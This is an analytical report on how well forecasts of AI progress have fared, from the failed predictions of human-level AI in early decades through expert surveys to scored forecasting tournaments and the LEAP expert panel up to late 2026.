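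The re-analysis also finds a mistake in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Short predictions are overrepresented among the failures even though the forecasters' habits never changed. The whole collection would show the same 3:2:1 mix only if the 2010 forecasters favoured shorter predictions, for example if six said 10 years, three said 20 and none said 30. A close match between the failed predictions and all predictions would therefore suggest that newer forecasters were predicting shorter waits than older ones, not that their habits had stayed the same.

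Predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a very similar number of years ahead, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and how far ahead it looked is only 0.13. The exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it about once in 64 times. The early public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, but six predictions are a small sample, and the 1972 survey, with ten times as many people, had a median of 50 years.

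Even a constant distance would not prove bad reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the decisive discovery has the same chance *h* of coming in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance of still having no such machine after *n* years is then

(1 − h)ⁿ

With *h* at 3.4 per cent, the chance that the discovery has not yet been made falls to one half after 20 years. If 20 years pass without it, the forecaster can consistently say "20 years" again. But someone who held this view in 1972 gave only a 15 per cent chance to a wait of at least 54 years, and should by now suspect that 3.4 per cent is too high, unless recent progress has raised *h*.

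The collection's forecasters were also not independent. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted from it, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). The institute that commissioned the search had links to the same circles. If experts and non-experts gave similar dates, one reason may be that many of them had read each other's work.

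### How the surveys moved

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask, though that choice strongly affects the answers. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds that AI would do Nobel-level research by 2045.

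Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report both votes and add a larger survey of their own from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The survey asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median dates were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. Seventy-two of the 170 had attended Oxford conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and their median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040. The other three groups, including the most-cited AI researchers, had medians between 2048 and 2050, so the overall median of 2040 depends a good deal on the conference attendees. The averages also exclude people who ticked "never", which 28 respondents did for the 90 per cent question.

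In 2016, Grace and her colleagues used a stricter definition of human-level AI, asking about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They kept this definition in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, reported by Michie | 67 people polled | Not asked | 2022 (median answer) | 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 27 |
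| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |

The jump from 2040 to 2061 came partly from the harder definition, so it isn't evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. The later rows are easier to compare. The even-odds date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the original two held similar views, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

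The researchers' estimates of the time left until human-level AI shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, which does not fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away. If one year's news could bring the expected date forward by 13 years, the previous estimate cannot have had much basis. Other current estimates vary widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, place the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as its expert panel's median, using a definition that excludes physical work.

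### Forty years, or 30 per cent

In the 2016 survey, the median respondent who answered in years gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of existing within 40 years. AI Impacts reports that among those who answered in percentages, the median chance at 40 years was only 30 per cent. The organisers had meant to ask the second group about 50 years, but a typing error changed it to 40, so the two figures can be compared directly.

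The second figure should have been 50 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the 32 tasks. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to the two wordings, as they did for the tasks. The answers may differ because asking when the chance will reach 50 per cent assumes that it will, while asking for the chance in a given year lets a doubter give a low number. The gap remained in 2023, when respondents put even odds 17 years ahead if asked for years and 34 years ahead if asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines these two estimates.

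Asking about jobs had a larger effect. In 2016, some respondents estimated when machines could do several specific occupations, and then all occupations. Their median for all occupations was 90 years, compared with 40 for all tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. Their estimate for the job of AI researcher alone was 50 years, also longer than for all tasks. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Forecasts also varied by where respondents took their first degree. In 2016, those who took it in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who took it in North America.

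### What can be scored before the event

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can only be proved wrong. All the forecast dates that have passed were wrong, but the same would be true of an excellent forecaster's record at this stage. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, the 2016 survey's date would be 26 years too late, and the 42 per cent of respondents in 1972 would have been right.

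Probabilities can be scored a little earlier. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, and Grace's respondents of 2016 gave it 10 per cent by 2025. It did not arrive by either date, so each forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. These near-perfect scores mean almost nothing, because forecasts of 1 per cent and 20 per cent would have scored 0.0001 and 0.04. Measuring calibration requires many events, and all these surveys concern the same one. Sarma and colleagues likewise list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

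Some surveys also asked about easier milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be judged. People at the 2009 conference gave even odds that AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and a Turing test by 2040. They came from the most optimistic part of the field, but both dates were too late. The verdicts below are this report's own.

| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
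|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, 27%: adult human level within 20 years | 1992 | Not reached | Not met |
| 1972, 32%: in 20 to 50 years | 2022 | Not reached, on a strict reading | Not met |
| 1972, 42%: in more than 50 years | After 2022 | Still possible | Not due; holding |
| 2006, 6 of 123 voters: every aspect of human intelligence within 10 years | 2016 | Not reached | Not met |
| 2009 median: school exam for nine-year-olds | 2030 | Language models, by 2023 | Happened sooner than claimed, by about seven years |
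| 2009 median: Turing test | 2040 | GPT-4.5, in five-minute conversations, 2025 | Happened sooner than claimed, by up to 15 years |
| Even-odds dates from the surveys of 2012 to 2023 | 2040–2061 | Not reached | Not due |

Whether a machine has passed the Turing test depends on the test's format. The organisers of the 2009 survey treated the test as covering all intelligent human behaviour, far more than anyone can check in five minutes.

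### Do the failed dates count against present ones?

The predictions of human-level AI that failed most spectacularly came from a handful of founders, and later writers exaggerated some of their words. In a 1972 poll of a wider group, the most common answer was more than 50 years, and in 2006 four voters in five said more than 50 years or never. This history supports a weaker claim than the common argument that a date in the 2030s or 2040s deserves disbelief because experts have announced human-level AI too early for seventy years. A survey of 1,714 researchers is more fairly compared with the 1972 poll, in which 59 per cent of respondents were too early and the rest may not have been.

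Failed predictions are better evidence about how forecasters chose their dates than about the technology. They would count heavily against present forecasts if today's forecasters were guessing without evidence, as Good was in 1959. Researchers' forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022 and depended on how the question was worded, which suggests that many are still guessing. But the forecasters of the 1960s had no machine that could converse or write a program, while those of 2023 did and changed their dates after seeing it. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that every date should be treated as much more uncertain. Their evidence best supports that conclusion, which is different from adding twenty years to each date. When researchers predicted dates for the 32 separate tasks in 2016, their largest errors came from predicting dates that were too late, with AI succeeding at mathematics decades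 before they expected.

However, those early successes do not show that 2047 is too late. The definition used for that forecast covers every task, so the date depends on whichever task takes longest, and the same researchers' forecast for folding laundry was at least five years too early.

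## Forecasts made since 2018 that have come due

Nobody can yet say which forecasters of human-level AI are right, but many of them have also made shorter-term forecasts, such as of next year's test scores or a company's revenue. Since 2018, many have published such forecasts with exact wording and a named source for settling the outcome, and some have added probabilities. Many of the forecasts concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Most looked less than three years ahead, so they should have been easier than the 20-year forecasts of earlier decades.

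### An investor's scorecard

Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, Benaich and his co-authors grade each one as a hit, a miss or a partial hit. A partial hit usually means they got the direction right but the size or the company wrong. By 2026 they had graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial hit earns half a point.

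Benaich's team grades its own forecasts, which is better than leaving them ungraded, as was usual in the long-range studies that Muehlhauser reviewed. The team never edits a prediction after publication and prints a reason for every verdict, so readers can check the grading. The graders use discretion mostly in awarding partial hits. The overall score is 48 per cent if partial hits all count as misses and 67 per cent if they all count as hits. In the latest round, five of the ten verdicts were partial, compared with eight of the previous 59. Without half points for partial hits, the score for that round is 20 per cent.

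The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. The same people decide what to predict and whether it happened, and they give no probabilities. They argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are of unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. That is reasonable, but they do not say how unlikely the events were. If each had a 20 per cent chance, luck alone would produce about 14 hits and 33 would be remarkable, but if each had a 50 per cent chance, 33 is about what luck would produce.

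An investor in AI companies also has a reason to talk up the industry, and a bold prediction attracts readers while a miss does the forecaster little harm. But the team's predictions did not always favor the industry. By its own account, one of its worst misses was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. The scorecard is good evidence of what the team predicted and whether it happened, but weak evidence of how much skill the correct predictions took.

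On predictions made up to 2024, counting half points, the team scored 75 per cent on what companies would do, 63 per cent on research, 44 per cent on hardware, and 38 per cent on both investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions each. Hardware scored low even though older studies found computers among the easiest subjects to forecast. The forecasts in those studies benefited from steady trends in price and speed, whereas this team's hardware misses included mergers between chip companies and the stock-market value of the Dutch machine maker ASML.

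Several predictions marked as misses came true later. For example, in 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so "met about three years late" would be a more accurate label.

### The Metaculus tournament

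In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, commissioned a forecasting tournament from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast answers to public questions. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the combined forecast that Metaculus showed when each question closed.

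The questions fell into four groups: benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in a branch of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasters assigned probabilities across a range of values, which allowed Prieto to test for bias. Suppose a forecast gave a 90 per cent chance that a model would score below 80 on a benchmark, and the model scored 80. The true value then falls at 0.9 on the forecast's probability scale, and the forecasters underestimated the score. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions.

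A statistical test found no overall bias in the forecasts across all 69 questions, but forecasts within some groups of questions were biased. Models improved on benchmarks faster than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators also came in slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance. The errors in opposite directions therefore offset each other, as they did in Levermore's 2023 scoring of the 2016 survey of 32 tasks.

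Prieto doubts that the overestimates reveal much about AI. Some of the computing questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

For accuracy, Prieto used a logarithmic score,

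S = log( f(x) / u )

where x is the true value, f(x) is the probability density that the forecast gave to it, and u is the density for someone who spreads probability evenly over all the values the question allowed. A score of 0 is no better than that, and higher is better. The tournament's average was 0.70, and about 70 per cent of the forecasts scored above 0. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The comparison is not quite fair, because a question that allows a very wide range of values makes u small and a good score easy. But prize money evidently did not make these forecasts unusually sharp.

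The forecasts were also too confident in one direction. Outcomes below the median forecast fell below the tenth percentile more often than between the tenth percentile and the median. With well-calibrated forecasts, only one in five of those outcomes would fall below the tenth percentile.

Somewhat surprisingly, forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and accuracy was no higher on questions with close to 100 forecasters than on those with 25. A larger crowd would therefore probably not have helped.

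### One essay from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* made predictions year by year. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents that work in groups. The essay predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that these technical claims held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not.

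The essay is famous because so much of it came true, and nobody has collected the comparable 2021 essays that people have forgotten, so it cannot show how well individuals forecast in general. The contrast between its technical and political claims is better evidence, because the same author made both at the same time. That contrast also matches the State of AI team's weak results on geopolitics.

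### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts on 172 questions, argued with one another and could revise their answers. FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

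By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
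| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, then by Prieto's reasoning an unbiased group would average about 50 per cent over many questions. All eight figures are lower. The four outcomes are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind them all, but the superforecasters' figures are too far below 50 per cent to put down to bad luck.

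The experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but their climate forecasts were less accurate. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which brought their forecasts closer to the outcome only in AI.

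Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the third percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, thoughtful forecasters can hardly improve on the baseline, and they lose a little accuracy each time they depart from it needlessly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast seems to have been slightly better than assuming no change,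 but not better than extending the trend.

A median helps because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. It helped little for AI in 2022 because most participants guessed too low.

FRI also tested whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose forecasts to trust on long-term ones, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament gives no reason to favour either the worried or the unworried. Accuracy may still be relevant to long-run judgement, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and participants' scores were close together. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters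 put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI on 31 December 2025. The 421 participants were not a representative sample. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results, 73 per cent said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

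In the table, the figures in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
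| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. The forecast for Cybench was clearly the worst. Epoch AI read the reasons that some respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because these would bring scrutiny.

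Some of the accuracy was luck. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 per cent too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 per cent too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups gave a forecast within a point of the actual result.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed two- to threefold growth a year, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

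Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 per cent to 2 per cent, but it was 0.6 per cent.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by saying 50 per cent each time. Many respondents correctly doubted that a model could invent a new kind of weapon, but overlooked that the weapons rating would also rise if a model could substantially help a novice.

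More than a hundred people on each question also gave a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87 per cent of the ranges did, compared with 70 per cent for Cybench and 58 per cent for revenue. The average over the seven questions that asked for a number was 77 per cent. That is close to 80 per cent, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes, so there were seven tests rather than several hundred.

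The group was about right on benchmarks, but *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to infer that the group's date of 2030 for human-level AI is also on track. The AI Futures Project, which published the piece and helped to run the survey, found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that two people can forecast the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

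### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and a sample of the public. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts the panel at more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Most of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken several of the forecasts.

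The forecast that proved wrong fastest was about programming. Late in 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent within a few weeks of the survey closing, by solving five of the 15 problems. The jump looks smaller given that, as a commenter noted, earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

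Another test came from METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and a model's score is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When the eighth round of LEAP opened on 20 April 2026, the highest score was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year. Part of the jump came from a delay in measurement, because a new model can be in use before METR has tested it.

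The experts' forecasts for later years were even more cautious. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means that the length doubles about every seven months. Yet the same experts gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030, which is only a little more than one further doubling in three to four years. Either they expected progress to slow sharply just after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters gave 2028, which requires a milder slowdown, and the public gave 2037.

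The largest surprise came in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

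Other forecasters had been no closer. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required a system working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a few months before the event, the best human and AI forecasters gave it a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026.

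Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP in August 2025, checked a wider set of its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and the AI experts somewhat less. Todd is on the panel himself and chose which questions to show, but he judges his own answers as strictly as the others'. He expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. They scored 94 per cent in September. AI Digest's readers, asked more than half a year earlier, had expected 40 per cent by the end of 2025.

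The table takes the revenue and workplace figures from Todd. The verdicts are this report's own.

| Forecast | Central estimate | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 | Happened sooner than claimed, by about a year |
| Experts: the same, end of 2030 | 33% | As above | Happened sooner than claimed, by about five years |
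| Most of the panel: share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Happened sooner than claimed, by months |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Happened sooner than claimed, by at least five months |
| Experts: AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | September 2026 | Happened sooner than claimed, by up to 14 years |
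| Experts: length of task done with 80 per cent success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not due; almost reached within three weeks |
| Experts and superforecasters: US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | One restriction, after release | Not due |

The last row shows how much a question's wording can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes an American export-control order that suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was dated 12 June 2026, two days after that round closed. It did not count because the question was about stopping a release, and both models were already out.

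### Why the forecasts ran low

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He had also been thinking in percentage points, although progress on many benchmarks is steadier in ratios. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent in one period is more likely to go from 10 to 20 per cent in a later one than from 10 to 12. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

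Superforecasters also went wrong because they habitually assume that things will stay much as they are. That assumption is usually right in politics, and the 2022 tournament showed how hard it is to beat, but it is nearly always wrong for a quantity that doubles every few months.

In July 2026, FRI announced that AI forecasting systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Yet Alexander writes that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI every year.

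The forecasters who expected the fastest progress have been the most accurate so far, but not on everything. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In Todd's judgement, the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been roughly right.

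### The panel's date for general intelligence

LEAP defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The date of 2050 that people quote from the panel is the median forecast assuming that this happens, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065.

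Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.5, or a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The experts' overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, which is around 2057, about seven years after the commonly cited date. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a conditional date of 2047, so by the spring of 2026 they were no longer the more cautious group.

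When a question can't be settled any other way, forecasters can be asked to predict the panel's future opinion, but their answers are easy to misread. FRI made that mistake in its first LEAP report, with a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick each description, and FRI presented those shares as the probabilities of the three outcomes. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would write 25 per cent for "rapid" while believing that its chance is zero. FRI corrected the report after critics pointed this out, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

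*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also criticises the descriptions, arguing that the slow scenario was already ambitious because it was more optimistic about household robots than a bullish Wall Street analyst who expected them around 2035. Panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option to choose.

LEAP questions the same panellists more than once, so it can also show whether they change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, FRI asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, whose record on AI had been the worst of the skilled groups, revised their view the most, from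 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.
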